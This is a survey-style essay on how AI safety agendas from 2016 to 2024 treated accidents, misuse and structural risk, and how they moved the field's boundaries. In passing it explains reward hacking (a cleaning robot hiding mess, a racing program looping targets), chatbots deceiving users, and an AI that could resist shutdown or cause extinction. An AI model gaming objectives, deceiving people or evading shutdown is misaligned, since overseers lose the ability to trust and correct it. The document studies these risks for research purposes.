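# Misuse, social impact and governance in AI alignment surveys since 2016

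## Accidents, misuse and structural risk in AI safety documents

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. AI alignment is a part of it, concerned with building systems that try to do what the people behind them intend. An outsider can learn where either field begins and ends from two sorts of document: research agendas, which select open problems and ask others to work on them, and surveys, which organise the research that already exists. Those boundaries have moved a good deal in ten years. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, confined themselves to accidents in machine-learning systems and left privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy to others. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, gave separate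 sections to malicious use, economic disruption and governance. (A large language model is a program that learns from huge quantities of text to produce more of it; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one.)

### Why a table of contents matters

The paper by Anwar and colleagues is both a survey and a research agenda. It discusses existing research on 18 challenges and poses more than 200 research questions, each meant to be about the size of a dissertation. They wrote mainly for junior researchers and people new to the area, and encourage them to pick the sections that match their interests. The contents list includes both the effects of language models on the workforce and the removal of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker can plant in a model during training. A student could fairly conclude that a thesis on either would count as work on AI safety. The 2016 paper, by contrast,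 listed only five problems, all of them about machine-learning systems going wrong by themselves.

Reviewers and funders can also use these contents lists to decide whether a submission or grant application belongs to the field, though it is harder to tell from outside how much they rely on the lists. A heading doesn't show that anyone is working on the problem, so the lists are better evidence of what their authors think belongs to the field than of how much work is done on each problem.

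### Where the three categories come from

Researchers often classify harms from AI by cause. An accident is unintended harmful behaviour by a machine-learning system that results from a poor objective, training process or implementation, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse is the deliberate use of a working AI system to cause harm, such as faking a video of a politician to disrupt an election. Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, markets or institutions, without a malfunction or a malicious user. This third category entered the discussion as a criticism of the other two.

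Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described the split between accident and misuse as already the prevailing one. They thought it focused attention on the last step before the harm, on the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved, when the chain of causes is often much longer. An analyst who asks only about accidents and misuse therefore ends up recommending things like ethical guidelines for engineers and punishment for culprits.

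Their historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so contributed to the outbreak and scope of the war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. For AI, their example was nuclear deterrence. If AI makes it easier for one state to track another's missile submarines, the second state can no longer count on striking back after an attack. It then has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its motives are defensive, and the resulting war might involve no AI system at all.

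On this account, the categories differ in whether changing one agent's behaviour or circumstances would prevent the harm. Removing a malicious user's motive or access prevents misuse, and a more careful engineer can prevent an accident, but with structural risk, a change in one agent's behaviour leaves the danger roughly unchanged. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, uses the same test to define structural risks. It describes them as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

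Zwetsloot and Dafoe also argued the converse, that existing pressures and institutions can produce what looks like a plain accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

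In the 2019 essay, structure is as much a way of explaining harms as a type of harm. Later authors have tended to treat it only as a type of harm. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, list structural risks beside accidents and misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, make much the same division into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks. Under this three-way division, the Uber crash counts as an accident, and it is easy to overlook the question of why the engineers disabled the brake.

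The categories are imprecise in other ways too, and Gabriel and colleagues describe theirs as a practical guide that need not divide the risks cleanly. Negligence is hard to classify. In the comments under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong about existential risk ("x-risk"), one reader took the post's author to mean that catastrophe could well come from negligence, which fits neither word. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, answered that calling a product failure an "accident" does not excuse the company, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested no particular person or organisation had done wrong. That seems right about ordinary usage, and it is a reason to use "structural" with some care, because a company that releases a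 product too early to keep up with its rivals has still made a decision.

### Alignment is narrower than safety

A system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what a given person or developer intends. Safety concerns whether harm follows once people use the system. Anwar and colleagues point out that an aligned system can still be unsafe, because it can try to do the right thing and lack the ability, or because a developer with bad intentions can use alignment to make it more dangerous. Misaligned behaviour can also be harmless, as in a well-known experiment that Gabriel and colleagues retell. A program learned to play a boat-racing game and scored more by circling through a loop of targets than by finishing the course, which its designers had not intended.

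Discussions of safety in this wider sense also use the terms "sociotechnical" and "governance". Sociotechnical research covers a system together with the people, organisations and institutions that build it, use it and live with its effects. Gabriel and colleagues complain that researchers who evaluate AI mostly test the model alone, and they ask for studies of how people behave with assistants, how assistants behave with each other, and how large numbers of assistants affect society. Governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer the development and use of AI. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2022) also includes policy and research efforts that aim at a good outcome.

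### One chatbot, three harms

Suppose a father asks a company's medical chatbot how much of a painkiller to give his small daughter. The chatbot confidently gives a precise dose that has no basis in any source, and she falls ill. This is an accident because nobody wanted the harm and the way the system works caused it.

Whether better alignment would have prevented the overdose depends on why the chatbot gave the wrong dose. Gabriel and colleagues separate capability failures from goal-related ones. If the chatbot simply lacked the knowledge, it may have been trying to help as its developer intended, and the company needed better data, more testing or a pharmacist to check the answers. If its training had rewarded answers that sound authoritative, whether or not they were true, the objective was wrong, and fixing that is alignment work. Shah and colleagues base their distinction on what the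 system knows. They call it misalignment when a system confidently gives an answer it knows to be false, against the developer's intent, and a mistake when the system doesn't realise that its output will do harm. They use "know" very broadly, and although their paper is about far larger harms than one overdose, they mean the categories to apply to AI in general. It is hard to tell from the wrong dose alone which of these happened. Better alignment would probably prevent a good share of such accidents, because an aligned chatbot with a fair sense of its own ignorance would decline to name a dose, but it would not prevent those where the system has no idea that it is wrong.

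A fraudster now asks the same chatbot for a message in the voice of a local clinic, telling a named patient that her prescription will lapse today unless she confirms her card details. This is phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted sender to extract information. Gabriel and colleagues note that it relies heavily on urgency and fear. The chatbot writes the message well and has not malfunctioned, so the harm is misuse.

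Whether alignment prevents this fraud depends on whose intentions the chatbot follows. If it is aligned with its user, it writes the message, and better alignment makes the message better. Anwar and colleagues take the developer's intent as their standard, and a developer who doesn't want to assist fraud can train the chatbot to refuse. But refusal works only where the request reveals its purpose. A fraudster can ask for a polite prescription reminder, as an honest clinic might, and add the payment link himself. Shah and colleagues' defences against misuse therefore extend well beyond the model's behaviour to monitoring, access restrictions, and security against theft of the model. If the fraudster builds the chatbot himself, aligning it with its developer helps him commit the fraud.

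In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) raise a version of this worry about catastrophic harms from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI agents with general intelligence. They accept that misaligned AGI would be dangerous, but argue that aligned AGI would also carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise that risk, although in principle alignment need not do so. Their remedies include robustness and methods for controlling AI systems, but they especially emphasize good governance. A fraudulent message from a clinic is far less serious than the catastrophes they have in mind, so the example illustrates their argument but gives it little support.

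Suppose next that the company fixes the doses and keeps the fraudsters out. Thousands of clinics, pharmacies and insurers now buy the chatbot or one like it and stop hiring people to answer patients' questions. Wages in that line of work fall. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe named labour displacement as a possible structural effect if AI makes it more attractive to replace workers with capital. The net harm depends on what other work people can find and how much patients benefit, which are questions for economists.

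Better intent alignment would not help the people who lose their jobs to chatbots, because each chatbot already does what its developer, buyer and user want. If anything, a more dependable chatbot would replace people faster. A single clinic that kept its staff would barely change the outcome, and it might have higher costs than its competitors. Retraining, tax policy, labour law or an agreement among employers could change the outcome, and all of these belong to governance.

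Even major labour-market disruption caused by chatbots can count as an alignment failure under the definition used by Gabriel and colleagues, who treat alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. They consider a system misaligned if, among other things, it disproportionately favours the developer or the user at society's expense. Under this definition, an alignment survey can include such disruption as part of its subject. Under the narrower definition, the disruption belongs only if the survey also covers safety and takes a sociotechnical view of it.

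Definitions like these let authors widen their subject, but they don't explain why authors did so when they did. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on the security and economic questions that AI raised, but they listed it as other people's work. Of the chatbot's three harms, their agenda would have covered only the invented dose. Eight years later, the survey by Anwar and colleagues also had sections covering the fraud and the lost jobs.

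## The 2016 decision to study only accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. They wrote largely for colleagues in machine learning, many of whom had little patience with talk of AI risk. Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, recalls four White House symposia that summer at which researchers kept insisting that the talks cover only short-term issues. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

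### An accident and its three sources

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case in which a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, but the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. To count as an accident, the harm must result from a fault in the machine learning.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the process goes wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective function, which is the formula that scores a system's behaviour and that the system is trained to maximise. Even a perfect learner with unlimited data will then do harm. Sometimes the designer knows the right objective but can't check it often, perhaps because only a person can judge the result, and the system guesses badly between checks. Sometimes the objective is fine, but the system has learned from too little or badly chosen data, or the model is too simple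 for what it has to learn.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" draws five research problems from these three sources and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Two of the problems come from a wrong objective. The first is negative side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but he can't list everything the robot should leave alone. He could instead penalise any difference between the room's present state and its starting state, but the robot would then also resist changes that other people make. A better baseline is the state the room would have reached if the robot had stood still, although stopping suddenly is hardly passive for a robot that is carrying something heavy.

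Another idea was to penalise the robot's power over its surroundings. An existing measure of this, called empowerment, is the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible future actions and its possible future states. Roughly, it counts how many distinguishable outcomes the agent can choose between. Amodei and colleagues noted that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, not how large its effects are. The choice of whether to press a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses has two outcomes, so it counts as only one bit.

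The other problem with a wrong objective is reward hacking, where the system satisfies the objective as written in a way that defeats its purpose. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can turn off its vision or cover the mess with something it can't see through.

Scalable oversight is the problem of an objective that takes too much effort to check every time. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones. It could always get this right by asking, but people wouldn't buy a robot that asked a question every two minutes. In the interview Conn published, Amodei gave Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute the example of a concert ticket, which is valuable the day before the concert and rubbish the day after. The robot has to learn from a few answers what people would want in cases it hasn't asked about.

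The last two problems arise even when the objective is right. Safe exploration means that a robot learning by trial and error can experiment with mopping strategies without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift means that a system behaves well in conditions unlike those of its training. Without it, a robot trained on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office or try to wash a pet with soap.

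For distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that often performs well in new conditions and can detect when it is performing badly. One existing method assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, while the relation between an input x and the right answer y stays the same. If p describes the training conditions and q the new ones, this means p(y|x) = q(y|x), and the designer can correct for the change by weighting each training example by q(x)/p(x). Amodei and colleagues objected that nobody can test this assumption without correct answers from the new conditions, which are usually scarce or missing, so a system that relies on it may fail without warning.

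### Six themes with one line each

Near its end, the paper lists six themes it leaves to others, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". Each theme gets one question, paraphrased here, and some references.

| Theme | Question | Works cited |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | How can we protect privacy when systems learn from sensitive data such as medical records? | 2 |
| Fairness | How can we make sure that systems don't discriminate? | 6 |
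| Security | What can a malicious adversary do to a system? | 6 |
| Abuse | How do we stop people from using systems to attack or harm others? | 1 |
| Transparency | How can we understand what complicated systems are doing? | 4 |
| Policy | How do we predict and respond to the economic and social consequences? | 4 |

They added that these topics were urgent and promising, and that some would probably overlap with their own. A footnote distinguishes security from abuse by which side the AI system is on. In a security problem, an adversary attacks a legitimate system, as when a criminal tries to fool face recognition. In a case of abuse, the adversary controls the system and attacks with it, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" program to break into a website. The only work cited under abuse is an open letter about autonomous weapons, which gave readers who wanted to study misuse little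 to start from.

The authors could leave out a theme and still value it. Olah wrote or co-wrote two of the four works listed under transparency. A year later, according to jefftk's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei said he wanted more safety-relevant work on transparency and on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make a system fail. Adversarial examples would fall under security in the 2016 list.

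The line between accidents and fairness was equally unclear. When Amodei explained distributional shift in interviews, he used the example of a Google photo system that had labelled Black people as gorillas. He blamed a combination of the classifier and its training data, in which the people were mostly white. The error was an accident by the paper's definition, since nobody at Google intended it, but it is also an obvious case for the researchers whose work the table lists under fairness.

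It isn't clear whether the six themes counted as AI safety. The heading over the list suggests that they did, but elsewhere Amodei and colleagues remark that public discussions often use "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk, and their title follows that usage. OpenAI's website announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), likewise describes the task as preventing accidents, which it explains as making AI systems do what people actually want. A newcomer who read the title and the five problems would have learned the narrow meaning.

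### Stated and unstated reasons

Amodei and colleagues gave two main reasons for their approach. First, they thought accidents could be discussed productively without extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective. Much of the public discussion had focused on these scenarios, which tended to invite speculation and imprecision. Second, they wanted problems that researchers could experiment on immediately and that were relevant to the most advanced systems of the day. They expected this practical work to help against a wide range of risks, both near and distant.

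These are good reasons for studying the robot and the vase instead of superintelligence, but they don't explain why one should study accidents instead of fraud or discrimination. Researchers could already run experiments on privacy and security in 2016, and the references in the list include practical attacks on deep-learning systems and a method for training such systems privately. Amodei and colleagues say only that a thorough overview of the six themes is beyond the document's scope.

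Neither of the two announcements that came with the paper mentions misuse, fairness or policy. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". OpenAI noted that many machine-learning researchers wondered how much safety research was possible yet.

Amodei explained further in a later interview (Wiblin 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*) that machine-learning researchers largely took AI safety to be about machines that would malevolently turn on their creators. Even those who didn't think so worried that talk of safety would feed such fears. Amodei found that the existing safety literature discussed utility functions and incentives too abstractly for him to see what to do with it. He had experience with speech recognisers that understood American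 speakers perfectly but did terribly on British or Indian accents, and he wanted general principles for preventing such silent failures.

Years later, Amodei discussed the paper in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the founders of Anthropic, the AI company he and Olah helped start. He remembers it as an attempt to procrastinate from another project that he has since forgotten. Another speaker, apparently Olah, calls it "almost a kind of political project". Many people didn't take safety seriously, so the plan was to collect problems that researchers agreed were reasonable and to find credible authors at several institutions. He talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publication. He thinks the problems haven't held up that well and that the paper mattered more for building consensus.

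The wish for consensus explains the silence about superintelligence better than it explains the six omissions. In the interview with Baum that Conn published, Amodei said he had never met anyone who objected to work on fairness, economic harm or internet security. Accident risk was the subject that needed respectable sponsors. Division of labour is a likelier explanation for most of the omissions. Other researchers were already working on privacy, fairness and security, while few were looking for general principles behind the failures Amodei had seen. In the same interview, he called research "a process of specialization", and he was content for someone who builds speech systems to leave social impacts to colleagues, as long as enough people in the field worked on them. But he was talking about researchers in general, and neither he nor Olah has given this as the reason for the paper's scope.

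Division of labour is also a rather poor explanation in the case of abuse, because the list points to hardly anyone who was working on it. Amodei was concerned about the danger, and told Wiblin that even if people made an artificial general intelligence safe, a disturbed individual, an organisation or a state could deliberately misuse it. None of these accounts explains why abuse got only a single line.

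### Broader agendas before 2016

A year earlier, a much broader agenda had attracted wide support. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) gave examples of research that would help society gain from AI and avoid its pitfalls. They drafted it with input from a 2015 conference, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. They argued that the research had to be interdisciplinary because it involved both society and AI, and the fields they included ranged from economics, law and philosophy to computer security. Their short-term priorities begin with "Optimizing AI's Economic Impact" and also include law and ethics.

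The 2016 paper acknowledges feedback from, among others, Erik Brynjolfsson and Michael Osborne, who had written about automation and work, and Ryan Calo, who had written about the law of robotics. Publications by these three make up most of the references cited in its one line on policy.

Insiders also favored a broad scope. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind, co-wrote the open letter (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). Surveys of more distant risks had been broad as well. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* covered regulation and other proposals for society alongside proposals for constraining or designing the systems themselves.

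Amodei and colleagues knew that their agenda differed from the 2015 priorities, which they described as covering several other topics and discussing accidents more briefly. Purely technical work on safety already existed, notably at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studied very advanced AI, but they found that work more philosophical and thought it had little to do with modern machine learning. The 2016 agenda was new in that mainstream machine learning researchers wrote it for their own colleagues and limited it to accidents.

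### Experiments and acceptance

By January 2017, Amodei had videos illustrating reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift (*Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe*, 2017). Universe was a platform on which programs learned to play computer games, including the boat race in which a program circled its targets instead of finishing. Amodei liked it because he could train a program on one racing game and watch how it misbehaved in another. But the platform was disappointing because its many parallel copies of a program ran out of step, which made learning hard, and by July OpenAI was giving it less emphasis.

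Another line of work lasted longer. In June 2017 Christiano, Amodei and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which addressed both reward hacking and scalable oversight. As Amodei described the method to Wiblin, the program begins by acting at random and shows a person two short clips of its behaviour. The person picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour the person would prefer, and the program trains to score well on those predictions. It then shows the person new clips to compare. The designer no longer has to write the objective as a formula, and the person has to judge only a small share of what the program does.

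The technique, later known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, became important well beyond computer games. In the founders' conversation, one speaker recalls that applying it to language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", since smaller models weren't capable enough for it to work. Others at OpenAI may have had other reasons. Still, treating safety as a machine learning problem led to a method for training language models, which is a bigger practical result than most research agendas produce.

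It is harder to judge how far the paper won over other researchers. Two months after publication, Amodei told Baum on Conn's recording that the reaction had been extremely positive, even from people who had publicly doubted long-term AI risk. He cited Oren Etzioni, whom a news article had quoted as saying, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Some of the other early praise came from people close to the project. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone, but she had given the authors detailed feedback on it. Holden Karnofsky (2016) of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, recommended it as a guide to the research his organisation would be most excited to fund, and disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisers.

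Amodei admitted to Wiblin that opinion inside OpenAI was mixed. Some colleagues now saw how one could work on safety, while others saw ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to advanced AI. Amodei didn't mind the resemblance. He told jefftk that safety researchers should aim to produce work that was valuable as machine-learning research even to people who didn't care about long-term safety, because practical use would keep it grounded in evidence.

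Williams and Yampolskiy's *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) is better evidence of the 2016 paper's influence. They called the 2016 paper a landmark and opened their account of AI safety with its five problems. They acknowledged that AI could displace workers and widen inequality, but left AI's effects on society outside the scope of their own paper.

### A designer who means well

In every example with the cleaning robot, the designer wants something harmless, a clean office, and things go wrong when the robot departs from that wish. If an employer instead wanted the robot to photograph the papers on people's desks, solving all five problems would make it a better spy, because it would leave the desks undisturbed, do the job instead of faking it, need little supervision, learn without breaking anything and work just as well in the next office.

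The definition also requires the harm to be unexpected, so a company that foresees harm to other people and accepts it for profit has not had an accident in this sense. Amodei and colleagues do consider outsiders once, in their discussion of side effects. They write that designers should really want to avoid negative externalities, meaning costs that fall on others, and that ideally a system would understand the people around it and avoid harming their interests. But they present this as a technical goal that the designer already shares, and they don't discuss what should happen when the designer doesn't share it.

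Even a well-meaning designer may not be free to use a safety measure that works. The Uber engineers, for example, switched off a working emergency brake under commercial pressure. The five problems are about how to build such safety measures. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later used real incidents to argue for a more sociotechnical account of safety.

The assumption can be partly defended, at least for its time. Williams and Yampolskiy found some degree of malicious intent in only eight of 92 incidents from a public database of AI failures. In three of the eight, people manipulated AI systems into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech, and in another someone spoofed a biometric check. Under the 2016 footnote, those four are security problems. One case, a faked video and audio of a public official, is clearly abuse. Two more involved no human attacker: a video-game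 AI exploited a bug to overpower the players, and Wikipedia bots kept competing over edits. The database contains only what people noticed and reported, and fraudsters have good reason to hide what they do, so the true share of misuse was probably higher. But someone looking at the reported incidents in 2016, or even in 2021, could reasonably have concluded that accidents were the larger problem.

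The restriction also assumed that researchers could study accidents separately from the economics and politics of AI. Amodei and Olah's company, Anthropic, later gave a reason to doubt this. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* says that, alongside the technical problem of alignment, the disruption of employment and of power within and between nations could be catastrophic in its own right. It adds that such disruption could make it harder for developers to build AI systems carefully.

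## Agendas that moved the boundary, 2018 to 2021

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a long report about abuse, began with an Oxford workshop for experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It appeared twenty months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had given abuse one line and one reference. Two of the earlier paper's six authors, Amodei and Steinhardt, also co-authored the report. Over the next three years, other authors widened the subject in different directions, while a group at DeepMind deliberately kept it narrow.

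### A separate report on misuse

Brundage and colleagues count a practice as malicious if it is intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Their report covers both attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model's training data, and attacks that use AI systems, such as writing scam emails with a model. The 2016 paper had kept these two kinds of attack separate.

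The report has three parts, on digital, physical and political security. In digital security, the main worry is that AI eases the trade-off between the scale of an attack and its effectiveness. A fraudster can send a crude message to a million people, or he can research one victim and write something she will believe, which is called spear phishing. If a machine does the research and the writing, he can send convincing messages to many people. The physical threats include swarms of thousands of tiny drones, which people could not steer remotely, and tricks that make self-driving cars crash. The political threats include mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked videos. Brundage and colleagues thought these were most serious in authoritarian states, but also feared they could undermine truthful public debate in democracies.

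*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended that AI researchers consider misuse when choosing what to work on, and that they explore risk assessment before publication and limits on access to some results. A year later, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 over a similar concern.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) excluded anything unlikely within five years, as well as indirect threats to security, such as those from mass unemployment. It also excluded a "race to the bottom" on safety between rival developers, and conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act so fast. It described such threats as real, important and urgent, but beyond its scope. Allan Dafoe, one of its co-authors, took up dangers of this kind a year later in his essay with Zwetsloot on structural risk.

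Brundage and colleagues justified a separate report by saying that nobody had yet analysed AI and malicious intent comprehensively. Research on AI's social implications had paid more attention to unintentional harms such as algorithmic bias. Their report gave misuse a substantial document of its own, but they still placed it outside AI safety. They described AI safety as an "adjacent area" concerned with unintended harm, and cited the 2016 paper as an example.

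### A survey with a policy section

Three months later, a survey of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) did include public policy. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the topic one of its five main sections. That section is roughly three pages long, compared with seven for technical design ideas.

The researchers cited in those three pages disagreed about regulation. Some wanted a global regulator, while others feared that regulation would limit the benefits of AI. Seth Baum, whom Amodei had debated in 2016, thought that outside rules could backfire because researchers would look for ways around them. He preferred measures that make researchers want to build safe systems, such as getting them to say publicly that they care about safety and reminding them when they lapse. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had found,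 counterintuitively, that sharing information between rival teams could make a race to build AGI more dangerous.

The rest of the section describes what governments and other bodies were doing. The European Union and its industry partners had committed over three billion euros to AI and robotics research, but there was still no overall policy framework. China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. Everitt and colleagues remarked that public policy on AGI could be said not to exist, since governments seldom separated it from general AI policy.

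The agendas in this section are evidence that safety documents did not simply start narrow and broaden over time. So is Sotala and Yampolskiy's older survey, which covered regulation before the 2016 paper appeared. Comparing a 2016 agenda with a 2024 survey exaggerates how much opinion changed, because someone writing an agenda has to choose what to include, while someone surveying a field has reason to include whatever its members have written.

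Everitt and colleagues also compared the research agendas of the time. Several included problems such as giving a system the right goals, but only the 2015 priorities by Russell and colleagues were broad enough to cover the legal, economic, political and military consequences of AI. Everitt and colleagues saw the malicious-use report and DeepMind's new ethics and society team as signs that many of the other organisations cared about these consequences too. These organisations evidently dealt with them in other reports and departments.

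### From one person and one system to many

The next agenda brought some of these concerns into technical research by taking up the extreme scenarios that Amodei and colleagues had set aside. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked how AI could lead to human extinction and which research might prevent it. They knew of no earlier technical agenda that discussed existential risk at length. They also said that the AI systems then in use posed no such risk, so harm from existing products was not their reason for widening the subject.

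Critch and Krueger's central concept is "prepotent" AI. Such a system would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try. They preferred this concept to superintelligence because a single ability might be enough to make a system prepotent. A virus, for example, can destroy a large animal by copying itself quickly, without being cleverer than the animal. They call a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. They think most prepotent systems would be misaligned unless people took great care, because humans need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and machines do not.

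Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as delegation. To hand a task to a system safely, a person must be able to understand the system, instruct it, and control it when instruction fails. Most research on catastrophic risks from AI had considered one person and one system. Critch and Krueger thought this focus could mislead, because the one-to-one arrangement would not last.

Critch and Krueger argue that soon after one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, there will probably be incentives that lead to many people and many systems being involved. They call this the multiplicity thesis. If a laboratory builds a powerful system that does exactly what the laboratory wants, outsiders affected by it will want a share in controlling it. The builders may also disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed the matter. They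 can make money by selling copies, and rivals who see what the system can do will try to build their own.

Harm can then arise even if each system serves its owner. Their example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing traders' use of automated systems. They also imagine companies that run without people, first in finance and supply chains and later in mining and forestry. If these companies could sustain an economy by trading with one another, humans would lose the bargaining power that comes from being useful. The companies' pollution or use of resources might then make the Earth uninhabitable, even though nobody in particular had built or released the machine economy. The 2016 paper had left job losses to economists, but here they become a possible route to extinction.

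If only one developer can control a powerful system, its rivals have a reason to race and neglect safety. A system that could take in the beliefs and values of several users would let companies or governments share control, which should make racing less attractive. Shared control might also restrain a party that would gamble with everyone's safety for its own political aims. But engineers have to build systems that allow it, so governance becomes partly a design problem. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that companies sharing control could collude against the public and break competition law, and that a committee can fall into groupthink or leave everyone assuming that someone else is responsible.

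They sort 29 research directions by the number of people and systems involved:

| People | AI systems | Directions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 12 | Explaining a system's decisions; learning a person's preferences; safe shutdown |
| One | Many | 8 | Models of coordination; systems that know they may be one of many copies |
| Many | One | 5 | Privacy for an overseeing committee; settling disagreements about plans |
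| Many | Many | 4 | Criteria for outside oversight; learning the terms of a social contract |

The committee example shows how a question about institutions can become a technical one. Members who suspect that a system is dangerous may hesitate to propose shutting it down if it could find out and make shutdown harder. Besides ordinary security measures, Critch and Krueger suggest borrowing from research on fairness, another theme that the 2016 paper left to others. Computer scientists had developed methods to stop a program from discriminating on the basis of certain information about people. Similar methods might help prevent catastrophe by stopping an AI system from acting on the committee's private discussions, even if it learned of them.

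The research direction on outside oversight is closer to regulation. Researchers would estimate how much computing power, data or other capacity a group would need to build a prepotent system, so that outsiders could require registration and audits above that level. Critch and Krueger compare this with American rules that apply only to farms above a certain size. They warn that published limits might encourage developers to stay just below them, as drivers do with speed limits.

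Whether anyone needs to do this research in advance depends on how well people will coordinate without it. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, a treaty banning chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed just 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cite the First World War, when generals' tactics lagged behind the machine gun. They don't say which example is the better guide, and they present their conclusion, that it is wise to prepare, as a value judgement. That judgement is reasonable, but it doesn't show that computer scientists should do most of the preparing. The ozone treaty suggests that diplomats could do much of it.

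The agenda is broad, but it leaves out a lot. Critch and Krueger consider terrorists who deliberately release a dangerous AI system, but their research directions don't explicitly address people who use AI to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Critch and Krueger also omit social harms short of extinction to keep the document focused, and say the omission doesn't reflect how important those harms are. Twenty of the 29 directions assume that a single person or united institution is in charge.

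### Two machine-learning agendas in 2021

In March 2021, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind extended the study of accidents to language models in *Alignment of Language Agents*, without adding other causes of harm. They pointed out that safety researchers had mostly imagined agents that act physically, like the cleaning robot. They read the 2016 paper as claiming that systems that only speak or recommend have relatively little potential to cause harm, and disagreed because a system that only produces text can still deceive or manipulate its reader.

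They covered only unintended, direct harms caused by a fault of the system's designers, such as a mistake in choosing the training data. Their paper would cover the chatbot that invents a child's dose if its designers had trained it badly. If the chatbot gave the right dose and the father misunderstood it, they would call that accidental misuse by a user. They listed such misuse among the "complementary" issues, along with malicious use, job losses, misplaced trust, worse performance for speakers of some languages and dialects, and benefits that go mostly to wealthier countries.

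Kenton and colleagues said they excluded these topics because other researchers had recently discussed the social effects of large language models, and they wanted to examine a different cause of danger. Later that year DeepMind published a separate taxonomy of harms from language models, led by Laura Weidinger, one of their co-authors. The March list of exclusions was more specific than the 2016 one, and it described problems with the same technology that the paper was about. Still, the existence of powerful language models had not been enough to make Kenton and colleagues include misuse and economics in an alignment agenda.

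Kenton and colleagues limited their scope but could not avoid every social question. If alignment means that an agent behaves as humans want, someone has to decide which humans. They mention a single person, a group, a company, a country and all of humanity as candidates. They also cite an argument by their co-author Iason Gabriel that the choice may affect which technical methods will work, so engineers can't simply wait for philosophers to make it.

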